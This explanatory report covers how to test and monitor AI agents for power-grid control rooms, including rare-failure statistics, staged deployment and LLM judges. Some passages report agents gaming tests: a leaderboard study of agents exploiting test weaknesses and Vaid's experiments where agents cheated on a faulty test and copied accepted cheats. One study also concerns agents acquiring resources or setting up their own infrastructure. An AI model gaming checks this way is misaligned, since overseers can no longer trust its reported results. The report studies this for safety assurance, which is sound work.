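In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised examples from 15 popular benchmarks to minimise wrong labels and ambiguous questions, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks. The leading models of the time still failed on some simple tasks, including elementary-school maths problems. Errors in the original answer keys had helped to hide these failures. If 3% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, developers may treat a score of 97% as nearly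 perfect and blame the remaining failures on the key.

Newer models may no longer fail on those problems, but the method is still useful. An operator could have engineers check every case where two good agents disagree with the answer key, and a random sample of the cases where they agree with it. The sample matters because the agents and the key can both be wrong in the same way.

A test set for control-room agents should keep ambiguous outage requests, because real requests are sometimes ambiguous. When it is unclear which line an engineer means, the agent should ask, and the test should count a suitable question as the correct answer.

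Agents may also exploit weaknesses in a test instead of doing the task, and *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found examples by examining their logs.

### Historical cases, simulators and written scenarios

An operator can test an agent on past incidents, in a simulator or on scenarios that experts have written. Each method provides some evidence that the others can't.

| Source of tests | What it can show | What it can't show |
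|---|---|---|
| Historical cases | Whether the agent copes with real, incomplete and misleading information | What a different action would have caused; how the agent handles events that have never happened |
| Simulators | What each possible action would cause; how often the agent fails across thousands of variations | How the agent handles effects that the simulator leaves out |
| Expert-written scenarios | Whether the agent copes with dangers that experts foresee but the records lack | How often such situations occur; a reliable answer where experts disagree |

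Historical cases are best for discovering what goes wrong. Someone designing a simulated truck test might not think of a brief overspeed that switches off the search for dangerous drops. Once an operator has found such a case, though, replaying it unchanged many times adds little. The agent might pass because it recognises the incident, and the operator would learn nothing about how it handles similar ones.

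A simulator can turn one incident into hundreds of test cases. A grid operator could rebuild last winter's ice storm, then vary the demand, the lines already out of service and the wording of the requests. The simulator would score the answers and could also show what would have happened if the operator had approved a request it refused.

The simulator's results are only as accurate as its model, as Rafy's tests with wrong line ratings showed. Comparing simulated flows with measurements from past outages would reveal some of the model's errors. The simulator's messages may also be tidier than real ones.

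Written scenarios are most useful for combinations that haven't happened yet, such as an ice storm during a telephone network failure. Experts can also describe situations that the simulator doesn't model, such as a repair crew that reports the wrong location. The truck study shows why one expert's verdict isn't enough. Where possible, the operator should define success by a measurable result, such as whether a line stayed within its limit, and have several experts judge the rest.

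The best test set for the control-room agent would probably combine all three. Past incidents would supply the kinds of failure, the simulator would supply most of the cases and their answers, and experts would fill the gaps. The operator would use several years of logs to re-weight the results. It could later check the mix by running the agent in shadow mode, where the agent handles live requests without affecting operations.

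The operator should also set aside some historical cases to check the simulator. Suppose the agent fails on 2% of simulated faults but on six of 30 real ones. The simulated cases are then almost certainly too easy, so the 2% figure is not a safe basis for a decision. However, 30 cases can reveal only a large difference. If the agent's true failure rate on real faults were 4%, it would fail on about one of the 30, and the operator would have no reason to suspect that the true rate was twice the simulated one.

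## Can the rate of rare failures be estimated before they happen?

Even with realistic tests and a correct answer key, estimating the rate of rare failures takes many tests. If an agent fails with probability p, an estimate from n tests has a typical relative error of about 1/√(np). To estimate a failure rate of one in 10,000 to within about 10%, an operator would need to see around 100 failures, which would take about a million tests.

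Several methods can estimate the rate of rare failures with far fewer tests by using knowledge about where failures occur or how they develop. If that knowledge is wrong, the estimate can be badly wrong. Most published trials of these methods on language models concern harmful answers to single prompts, a much simpler case than an agent's work in a control room.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling tests hard cases more often than they occur and then gives each result a weight to correct for this. Suppose that case x has probability p(x) in real use and q(x) in the test, and that h(x) is 1 if the agent fails on it and 0 otherwise. After n tests, the estimate is:

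failure rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Re-weighting test results by the operational profile is the same correction applied to whole groups of cases.

For example, requests made during ice storms might be one in 1,000 of a control room's requests but half of the 10,000 test cases. Each storm case has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and every other case a weight of about 2. If the agent fails on 50 storm cases and nothing else, its estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, or one in 100,000.

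This estimate depends on the agent almost never failing outside storms. A single failure on an ordinary request would count as much as 1,000 storm failures and raise the estimate to about 21 in 100,000. The 5,000 ordinary cases without a failure show only that the agent fails on fewer than about six in 10,000 of them. The operator would need another reason to believe that ordinary requests are as safe as the estimate implies.

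*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to the randomness in a language model's answers. The researchers altered the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. They tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. Estimates from 1,000 samples per request generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000, and across all their tests the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting.

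The altered model must be able to produce every answer that the original can, or the estimate will leave some failures out. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, show how badly a search can miss failures. They tried to estimate how often random text would make small models choose a particular next word. The true rates, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, were known because earlier researchers had run the models on more than four billion random inputs. For the rarest words, importance sampling often found no input that produced the word and returned an estimate of zero, which an operator could easily mistake for evidence of safety.

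The results are also hard to reuse if the definition of failure changes. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) used Angell and colleagues' method to estimate how often a model wrote very toxic stories. A second estimate, made from the same samples but with a lower toxicity threshold, was 58% too low. Similarly, a grid operator couldn't rely on samples from a search for actions that overload lines to estimate how often the agent causes voltage problems.

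This estimate is harder to make for agents because the weight of a whole run is the product of the weights at each step. If the altered agent was twice as likely as the original to make each of 20 choices, that run's weight would be about one millionth. A few runs with much larger weights could then determine the estimate. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns but tested only single answers. Their method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which an operator renting a commercial model usually doesn't have.

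They also found that ordinary rewording can greatly change the risk. When they rephrased a question about spreading xenophobia, one model's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. An accurate estimate for one wording of an outage request might therefore be of little use for another.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation, a form of multilevel splitting, treats a rare failure as the last of several stages that are each fairly common. If F₁ to F_m are the stages and F_m is the failure itself, then:

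P(failure) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F_m given F_m−1)

Suppose an agent's actions push a power line above 80% of its limit in one simulated run out of ten. The tester keeps those runs and creates many variations of them, and one in ten of the variations goes above 90%. The tester repeats this for 95% and 100%, and each time one in ten variations crosses the new threshold. The chance of an overload is then 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. With 1,000 runs at each stage, this takes 4,000 runs, and about 100 runs cross the threshold at every stage. The same number of ordinary runs would probably contain no overloads.

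The tester needs a good measure of how close a run is to failure. Liu and colleagues compared several measures using a small model that writes a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. Their method regularly pauses generation, groups the unfinished stories by how close they seem to toxicity, and generates more continuations from the rare groups. They ran each version of the method 40 times, with 14,336 samples each time.

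| Measure of progress | Repeats that found no toxic story | Efficiency (direct counting = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Toxicity of the story so far | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Model's internal activity, then toxicity | 2.9% | 2.16 |

Direct counting with as many samples would find no failures about 84% of the time, so a random measure was less efficient than direct counting. Scoring the toxicity of the story so far was also less efficient, apparently because the first few words reveal little about how a story will end. The best measure was only twice as efficient as direct counting, and its estimates varied between repeats by more than the failure rate itself.

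Some failures have no intermediate stages. An agent that confuses two lines with similar names can go from a safe action to a fatal one in a single step, with no rise in loading beforehand. Subset simulation based on line loading would not find this failure any faster than ordinary tests.

The tester also has to create realistic variations. Parulekar and Liu varied the model's internal activity, using an assumed distribution to keep the variations realistic. They traced some of their worst underestimates to extreme values that the distribution didn't describe well. A rival method that tended to overestimate did better when they penalised underestimates heavily. A grid operator should probably prefer overestimates too, since they lead to unnecessary precautions rather than a possible blackout.

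### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict the worst case among many prompts from a much smaller number. For each prompt, they estimate the probability p that the model gives a harmful answer. This is more informative than a pass or a fail, because a prompt that passes once may still fail one time in 100. They convert each probability into a score:

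ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The statistical theory of extremes suggests that, among the riskiest prompts, this score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. If ψ(n) is the score that one prompt in n exceeds, then:

ln(1/n) = a × ψ(n) + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Suppose the line puts the worst probability at 0.1% among 100 prompts and 1% among 1,000. −ln p then falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Because the line is straight, −ln p falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, so the worst probability would be about 4.6% among 10,000 prompts and 13% among 100,000.

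The tests mainly used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When 900 prompts were used to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off.

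The worst prompt is only part of the risk. If one answer to each of n prompts has probabilities p₁ to p_n of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_n)

If a control-room agent had a one in 100,000 chance of making a harmful error on each request, it would have about a 52% chance of making at least one such error in a year of 73,000 requests, although no single request would look risky. Jones and colleagues also forecast this kind of cumulative risk, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average when they started from 1,000 prompts.

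Their method assumes that future prompts are of the same kinds as the tested ones. A test on summer outage requests would not predict failures in an ice storm, however well the line fitted. The forecasts also depend on only ten prompts, so a different test set could change them considerably, and the researchers never forecast failures for more than a thousand times as many prompts as they tested. A year of the control room's work is 73 times the 1,000 tested requests, well within that range. But the operator would have to run each request many times to measure its failure probability, and a fault that no tested request triggers would not affect the ten highest scores.

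### Proving most cases safe

A proof can remove the need to test most inputs. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, use a solver, a program that checks logical statements, to prove that software behaves correctly over whole ranges of inputs. They then test only the rest. If the unproved part makes up a share w of real inputs, and n random tests inside it produce no failures, the zero-failure bound gives:

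failure rate ≤ w × 3/n

In their example, a safety monitor usually receives small readings. One call to the solver proves that the monitor behaves correctly for every reading below 50, which covers 99.43% of inputs. Above 50, the monitor's behaviour depends on a condition that the solver can't analyse. Testing only those readings makes each test about 176 times as informative as one drawn from all inputs.

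The smaller the unproved part, the fewer tests are needed. If a proof covered all but a millionth of real inputs, a target of one failure in a billion would only require a failure rate below one in 1,000 on the rest. Showing that takes 3,000 tests without a failure instead of three billion.

Ray and Thakkar tried their tool on 126 programs from a public collection. It calculated the exact failure rate for 59 of them, compared with 51 for a version that relied only on proof and none for one that relied only on sampling. They left out another 475 programs, many of which used features the tool didn't support or took too long to analyse.

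The method requires a program that always gives the same output for the same input, an error-free solver and an accurate distribution of inputs. The last requirement is demanding when w, the probability of an unproved input, is tiny. If unproved inputs occur once in 100,000 cases instead of once in a million, the same 3,000 tests support an upper limit on the failure rate that is ten times higher, one in 100 million.

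No solver can currently analyse a large language model this way, but the gate that checks its actions may be simple enough. Even then, if one line rating in 10,000 is wrong, an operator can't claim that all but a millionth of cases are safe, whatever the solver has proved about the gate's code.

### Clean records on a chain of steps

Some harm can happen only after several things go wrong in order, so evaluators can test each step separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out how much evaluators can conclude from such tests. It covers dangerous tasks that an agent might complete, such as acquiring resources or setting up its own computing infrastructure, and not accidents. Evaluators start the agent from a prepared position at each step of the task and see whether it gets past, and a record with no successes is called a clean sheet.

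The researchers reanalysed a published test in which two early Gemini models each failed ten times at all four steps of a task. They asked how many attempts, each a single try at one step, a model could make once deployed before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, with 97.5% confidence.

Forty clean results are compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8% at every step, since (1 − 0.088)⁴⁰ is about 2.5%. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, it must pass all four steps in a row, which has a probability of 0.088⁴, or about one in 17,000. Such a run can end at any attempt from the fourth onward, so for B attempts the chance of completing the task is at most:

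(B − 3) × 0.088⁴

This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a more exact computer-assisted proof raises the figure to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, with any number of failures between them. The same forty results then support a figure below 1% for only ten attempts.

The gap widens as the number of attempts grows. Suppose the control-room agent makes 73,000 attempts in a year, and the limit is again a 1% chance of completing the chain. By the same calculation, 192 clean results would be enough if every failure resets progress, but about 330,000 would be needed if progress is kept.

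An operator could apply this to accidents by treating each safeguard as a step. A blackout might require the agent to misread the network, recommend a dangerous outage, and get it past both the gate and the engineer. If the engineer stops the outage and the agent starts afresh on the next request, every step has to happen again before there is a blackout. But if the misreading stays in the agent's notes, the first step is already complete when the next request begins.

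The mathematics holds for accidents only under three strict conditions. First, the harm must require every step, in order, with no other route to it. This condition fails if an engineer can carry out a recommendation without sending it through the gate. Second, the prepared tests must be at least as likely to defeat each safeguard as the situations that arise in service. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that their tests don't check this, and they cite earlier research finding that step-by-step estimates can understate how often agents complete whole tasks. Third, the chance of passing a step must never rise above the tested figure, whatever has happened before.

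### When one failure makes the next more likely

That last condition allows evaluators to multiply the probabilities. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that multiplying can give the wrong answer without it, using a two-step task and a hidden condition that is present with probability r. The agent passes both steps if the hidden condition is present and neither if it is absent. Separate tests of the two steps would each find a success rate of r, so an evaluator who multiplied them would expect the agent to complete the task with probability r², when the true probability is r. If r is 1%, the estimate would be one in 10,000 instead of one in 100.

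In a control room, the hidden condition could be any common cause, such as an outdated network model that both the agent and the gate use. Even if separate tests included a realistic share of wrong data and measured each safeguard's failure rate correctly, multiplying those rates would give the wrong estimate of how often the safeguards fail together.

If the probabilities can be multiplied, the 192 clean results support a chance of about one in eight million that any one request passes all four steps. If the steps could depend on one another in any way, an older result that the paper cites supports only about one in 52. To justify a figure near one in eight million, the operator would have to test the whole chain together or show that the safeguards share no data, software or assumptions.

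Agents that read one another's work can create this kind of dependence themselves. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to see whether cheating would spread among them. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test and required agents to report an impossible task.

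When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4% among those that saw only honest work. If three such agents handled a task one after another and each cheated independently 7% of the time, all three would cheat about once in 2,900 tasks. If the second and third agents each cheated 94% of the time after seeing the previous agent's cheat accepted, all three would cheat about once in 16 tasks.

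Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Checking the work gave only partial protection. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat copied it. Warnings from honest agents worked better. After three rounds, cheating in the networks was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

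The results varied greatly with the model and the task. Most experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. On a second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the figures don't show how often cheating would begin or spread among agents that run a power grid.

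An operator can't calculate the failure rate of a group of agents from tests of each one alone. If several agents share a log of past decisions, the operator should test them together, plant a wrong but accepted decision in the log and count how many agents repeat it.

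## Can evaluation in production supply the missing evidence?

Live work shows how an agent handles the real mix of requests, the current state of the network and any changes since the test cases were recorded. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) treats live traffic as the final benchmark because no recording fully matches it. But mistakes in live work can do harm, so operators usually give an agent more freedom in stages.

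### From replay to wider action

Guides differ slightly on the stages. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026) recommends replaying past cases, then shadow mode, then low-risk tasks with a fixed fallback, and finally a randomised comparison. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds simulator tests at the start. A control room would also have a long period in which the agent only advises.

| Stage | Evidence it adds | What it can't show | Reasons to go back a stage |
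|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | Whether the agent handles recorded situations | How it handles situations that are new since then | The agent fails cases it used to pass |
| Shadow mode | Errors and delays on live requests | What its actions would lead to | It misses a dangerous request, or live requests differ from the test cases |
| Advice with approval | How engineers use its recommendations | How safe it would be without them | An engineer catches a dangerous recommendation |
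| Limited action | Real effects of small, reversible actions | How it handles work outside its limits | It takes a harmful action, or the gate blocks far more proposals than before |
| Wider action | Performance across the whole job | The rate of failures too rare to have occurred yet | The model, tools or network change, or the fallback becomes unavailable |

In shadow mode, the agent answers live requests, but its answers have no effect. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) points out that records of these runs can become new test cases. In 60 days, the control-room agent would receive 12,000 requests, about 120 of them dangerous. If it caught all 120, the zero-failure bound on its miss rate would be 2.5%. A trial of this size is enough to reject a poor agent but not to show a miss rate of one in 1,000.

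Shadow mode works best when one decision doesn't affect the next. Suppose an agent is restoring power after a storm and would close a different switch from the one the engineer chooses. The next readings show the network after the engineer's action, so nobody learns how the agent would have handled the results of its own choice.

A shadow phase can find faults quickly. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that checks the output of a live agent system for signs of made-up content. On its first day in shadow mode, it raised a false alarm because about ten sources legitimately used the same star-rating field. The alarm would have recurred daily, so the developers corrected the rule that day, and the monitor raised no alarms in the next 26 days.

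That fix was useful, but 26 days without a false alarm are still compatible with false alarms on up to 11% of days. The monitor raised no true alarms either, so this period gave no evidence of how often it would catch a real fault.

In the next stage, the agent gives advice, as in the pilot that CAISO's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* describes. The operator can then count how often engineers accept, change or reject a recommendation, but it can count only the errors that engineers notice. It could also run a randomised comparison by switching the agent on for randomly chosen shifts, or by introducing it to one control room after another in random order (a stepped-wedge design). This could show whether the agent saves time or changes the number of needless studies, but blackouts are too rare to compare in this way.

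Software companies often begin limited action with a canary release, which sends a small share of traffic to the new version. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours, with an immediate return to the old version if results get worse. This suits a website with millions of visitors, but in the control room, 10% of requests over 48 hours is only 40 requests, of which fewer than one would be dangerous on average. Even if the agent handled all 40 correctly, its failure rate could still be as high as 7%, so this stage would have to last for months.

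*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes extending a new system's use only as fast as its safe operation justifies. Past safe operation supports a small extension more strongly than a large one. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule for an observer with no prior opinion, 1,000 decisions without a failure give a 91% chance that the next 100 will also be free of failures, but only a 50% chance that the next 1,000 will be.

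Most operators will have some prior opinion, and any doubt about it counts heavily, as in conservative Bayesian reasoning. Strigini (2025) gives the example of someone who is 90% sure that the chance of a mishap per mission is one in ten million, but thinks it could otherwise be one in 100. The overall chance is then about one in 1,000.

If a system might have a fault that causes a mishap once in 100 missions on average, then after 500 missions without one, the chance of a mishap on the next is about one in 135,000, because a system with that fault would almost certainly have failed by then. A fault that causes a mishap once in 1,000 missions is harder to rule out, and the chance after 500 safe missions would be about one in 16,000.

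Before each stage begins, the operator should also set the conditions for ending it, as *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends for limited releases. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) says an organisation should specify which decisions a person reviews in advance, which afterwards and which not at all.

### Checking the results every day

Most statistical bounds assume that the number of tests was fixed in advance, but operators rarely fix it. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes a team that watches a reliability dashboard and releases its agent when the score looks good enough. Each check gives a bad agent another chance to seem good by luck, and with enough checks a misleading result becomes almost certain.

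One remedy is to treat the evidence as a bet. Suppose the operator wants to show that the agent fails on fewer than one decision in 1,000. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the opposite claim, that the agent fails at least that often. If it expects a true rate of about one in 10,000, it can multiply the stake by 0.9999/0.999 after each correct decision and by 0.0001/0.001 after each failure. After n decisions with k failures:

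stake = (0.9999/0.999)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × 0.1ᵏ

If the agent fails at least once in 1,000 decisions, the bet is fair at best, and the stake does not grow on average. Ville's inequality, which *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) recommends for continuous monitoring, then implies that the stake has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This guarantee holds even if the operator checks every minute and stops whenever it likes.

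An agent with no failures reaches 20 after 3,327 decisions, compared with about 3,000 for a test of fixed length. Each failure adds about 2,560 decisions to the number needed. The operator can therefore continue after a failure without having planned for it. In an ordinary test, doing so would raise the chance of approving a bad agent. However, the guarantee requires the claim to hold for each decision, whatever happened before. For example, an agent that performs perfectly until an ice storm and then fails all day could pass before the first storm.

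Simpler methods exist but suit common errors better. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a margin of error that stays valid at every check:

margin = √(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

Here δ is the accepted chance of ever being wrong. With δ at 5%, the margin of error after 30,000 decisions is still two percentage points either way. That is adequate for tracking the share of requests that the agent needlessly sends for study, but far too wide to measure failures that occur once in 10,000 decisions.

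Such a test does not detect changes that happen after the agent passes. In a deliberate trial of the software behind *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, a certified process kept its certificate through 340 failures in a row. The operator therefore needs a second bet in the opposite direction, whose stake grows when the agent fails. If each failure multiplies the stake by ten and each correct decision reduces it by 0.09%, two failures in the first nine days raise it above 20 and set off an alarm.

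A long run without failures makes this alarm slower to go off, because the stake shrinks every day. After a month without any, it would take four failures in quick succession to set it off. Restarting the bet each month solves this, but each restart carries up to a 5% chance of a false alarm.

### Near misses and blocked actions

An alarm based on failures can only go off after failures happen. If the control-room agent's failure rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the first failure takes five days on average to occur, with a one in 20 chance of taking more than 15. A single failure is also weak evidence that the rate has risen, since the old rate would produce at least one failure in about 10% of five-day periods.

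Blocked actions are much more common than harmful ones. Suppose again that two of the agent's 200 daily proposals are unsafe and that the gate misses 1% of them, which gives one harmful action in 10,000 decisions. If the agent got worse and made 20 unsafe proposals a day, the gate would block about 20 instead of two, and the operator would notice within a day, probably before any harm occurred.

The gate could cause the same rise in harm. If it began to miss 10% of unsafe proposals, the number it blocked would fall only from 1.98 to 1.8 a day, too small a drop to notice. The operator could test for this by planting unsafe proposals that the software never carries out. Thirty planted proposals would have a 96% chance of exposing a gate that misses 10%.

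Planted proposals won't reveal a wrong line rating if the operator uses the same rating to decide which proposals are unsafe. Near misses can help. If the gate predicts that an action will load a line to 80% of its limit and the measured load reaches 95%, something in the network model is probably wrong, even though no limit was exceeded. *CUBICS* (2026) also counts near misses among the evidence for safety claims, since waiting for enough rare accidents is impractical.

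*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) shows how to update the estimated reliability of a safeguard from such counts. If earlier evidence is worth s successes in t trials, and the safeguard then works y times out of n, the new estimate is:

(s + y) / (t + n)

If a gate succeeded in 99 of 100 earlier trials and then blocks 27 of 30 planted proposals, pooling the results gives an estimated success rate of 126/130, or 97%. The recent result alone gives 90%. An operator who suspects that something has changed should give the earlier trials less weight, because at full weight they would hide the decline.

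Counting blocked actions also requires knowing whether they were dangerous. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out that a safe outcome after a self-driving car brakes doesn't prove that it needed to brake. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if the car hadn't braked, usually in a simulation that may be wrong. A grid operator could run each blocked outage through its simulator, preferably with fresh measurements.

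They also find that logs with too little detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when analysts try to be cautious. In one example, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four errors" would not show how many of them were missed dangers, which could be anywhere from none to all four.

### Error budgets

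Teams that run online services often manage reliability with an error budget, the amount of failure a target allows. A target of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of outage in 30 days. While budget remains, the team can release changes quickly. Once the budget runs out, the team stops releasing new features and works on reliability.

This gives developers and operators an agreed rule for when to slow down, and an agent's operator could use the same rule for minor errors. A target of 99.9% accuracy would allow the control-room agent six errors in a month of 6,000 recommendations. But six needless studies would waste a few hours, while one order to energise a line under repair could kill someone. If both kinds of error counted against the same error budget, a month with five needless studies and one death would meet the target.

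Separate budgets solve only part of the problem. The operator could allow 60 needless studies a month and stop making changes when the agent exceeds that. For dangerous errors, the SIL 1 limit of about one in 830,000 recommendations would give a monthly budget of 0.007 errors. The agent would make no dangerous errors in almost every month. A single one would use up more than 11 years' budget, so this budget would reveal a problem only after the harm was done.

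For irreversible errors, the operator therefore needs to set a limit on warning signs, such as unsafe proposals that the gate blocks or lines that come unexpectedly close to overload. The operator should stop and investigate after any actual harm, however much of the other budgets is left.

### LLM judges on live traffic

Live requests arrive without an answer key, and people can't check every answer to a busy service. Many developers therefore use an LLM judge to look for violations. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains a violation, and that the judge catches 90% of violations but also flags 1% of acceptable answers. Out of 100,000 answers:

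| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable answers | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, about 8%, are correct. An operator who counted every flag as a violation would estimate the violation rate at 1.1%, about eleven times the true rate.

People can correct this estimate by labelling a sample of answers and seeing how often the judge agrees. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that, written in terms of violations, is:

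violation rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

If the judge flags 90 of 100 known violations and 10 of 1,000 acceptable answers in the sample, the corrected rate is (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 0.1%, which is the true rate.

However, the corrected rate depends heavily on chance in the labelled sample. If the judge happened to flag 13 of the 1,000 acceptable answers instead of ten, the corrected rate would be below zero, and if it flagged seven, the rate would be 0.4%. Lee and colleagues therefore calculate the uncertainty from both the live data and the labelled sample. By their variance formula, estimating this violation rate to within about 20% would take more than 300,000 labelled acceptable answers. People could reach the same precision without a judge by labelling about 25,000 random answers.

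The correction is much more useful when errors are common. In one of the researchers' examples, the judge catches 70% of wrong answers and accepts 90% of correct ones, and about 200 labelled answers are enough to estimate accuracy within a range of ten percentage points.

When violations are rare, the judge is better used to choose which answers people should read. In the control room, it would flag about two answers a day, few enough for an engineer to check them all. Engineers would also need to check a random sample of the answers it passed. If they found no violations in a sample of 3,000, up to one in 1,000 of the remaining passed answers could still contain one, so the judge could be missing about as many violations as it catches.

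The correction can become wrong when the model changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the same judges mark answers from two small language models. On biology questions, one judge's catch rate exceeded its false-flag rate by 0.53 for one model's answers and by 0.18 for the other's. Applying one model's correction to both could rank the worse model first with high confidence.

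Suppose that a new model in the control room writes longer explanations and the judge's false-flag rate rises from 1% to 1.5%. With the old correction, the estimated violation rate would jump from 0.1% to almost 0.7%, even though the agent was no worse. A fall in the false-flag rate would be more dangerous, because it could hide a real increase in violations. The operator should therefore label a new sample after every model update.

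### Faults that tests missed

An agent can get worse even if nobody changes its model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the systems that ran its Claude models in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

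The second fault sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third made some models occasionally discard the most likely next word. It came from an old bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into machine instructions. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations and released changes to small groups first. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The faults also produced different symptoms on different equipment, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Users' complaints led the company to investigate. It has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

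The average of 0.8% understates the risk to any one customer. After one request went to the wrong server, later requests in the same exchange were likely to go there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic released the first fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. The control-room agent would have made 6,000 recommendations in that time, and its operator would have seen no change in the model's name.

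An operator can look for such faults by running a fixed set of cases through the live system every day. With 100 cases, though, a fault that affects 0.8% of requests would affect about one case a day, and the agent might still get that case right. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* therefore stresses that analysts must distinguish a real decline from normal variation between runs.

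The wider practice of monitoring AI is still immature. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. Practitioners had trouble detecting drift, getting correct answers to compare with live results, and collecting logs scattered across many computers. They also disagreed about how often to test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* likewise finds no consensus on how often to retest AI in defence.

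One way to choose a testing interval is to estimate how much harm could occur between tests. If a fault raised the control-room agent's failure rate to one in 1,000 just after a weekly test, it would cause 1.4 failures on average before the next test. That test would need about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of revealing the fault. NIST may give operators more specific advice. It is preparing guidance for sectors such as energy, water and transport, according to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

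### What survives an update

A deliberate update can also invalidate earlier test results, so *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends comparing every version with the last. Discarding all the old evidence would be wasteful, but keeping it all is justified only if nothing important has changed.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, work through an example that falls between these extremes. A hypothetical self-driving car has operated without failure in winter, and an assessor wants to show that its failure rate in summer is at most one in 1,000. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80% confident that the failure rate in each season is below one in 10,000. Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter cases provide as much evidence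 of summer safety as about 120 failure-free summer cases.

A longer winter record would add little. With 200 summer cases, the assessor's confidence rises from 84% with no winter cases to 90% with 1,000, and then levels off. The remaining doubt is whether the two seasons are comparable, which more winter driving can't resolve.

The researchers kept the car's software the same and left updates to future work, so an operator can't simply apply the figure of 120 to a new language model. The operator would first have to justify being 90% confident that the new model was no more likely to fail on the operator's network. A vendor's claim of better average performance wouldn't be enough, since the new model could be better at routine requests but worse in storms.

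When an operator replaces the agent's model, it can keep its test cases and its estimate of how often each kind of request occurs. Its tests of an unchanged gate also remain useful if the new model's unsafe proposals resemble the old model's. But the old agent's record of correct decisions loses most of its value.

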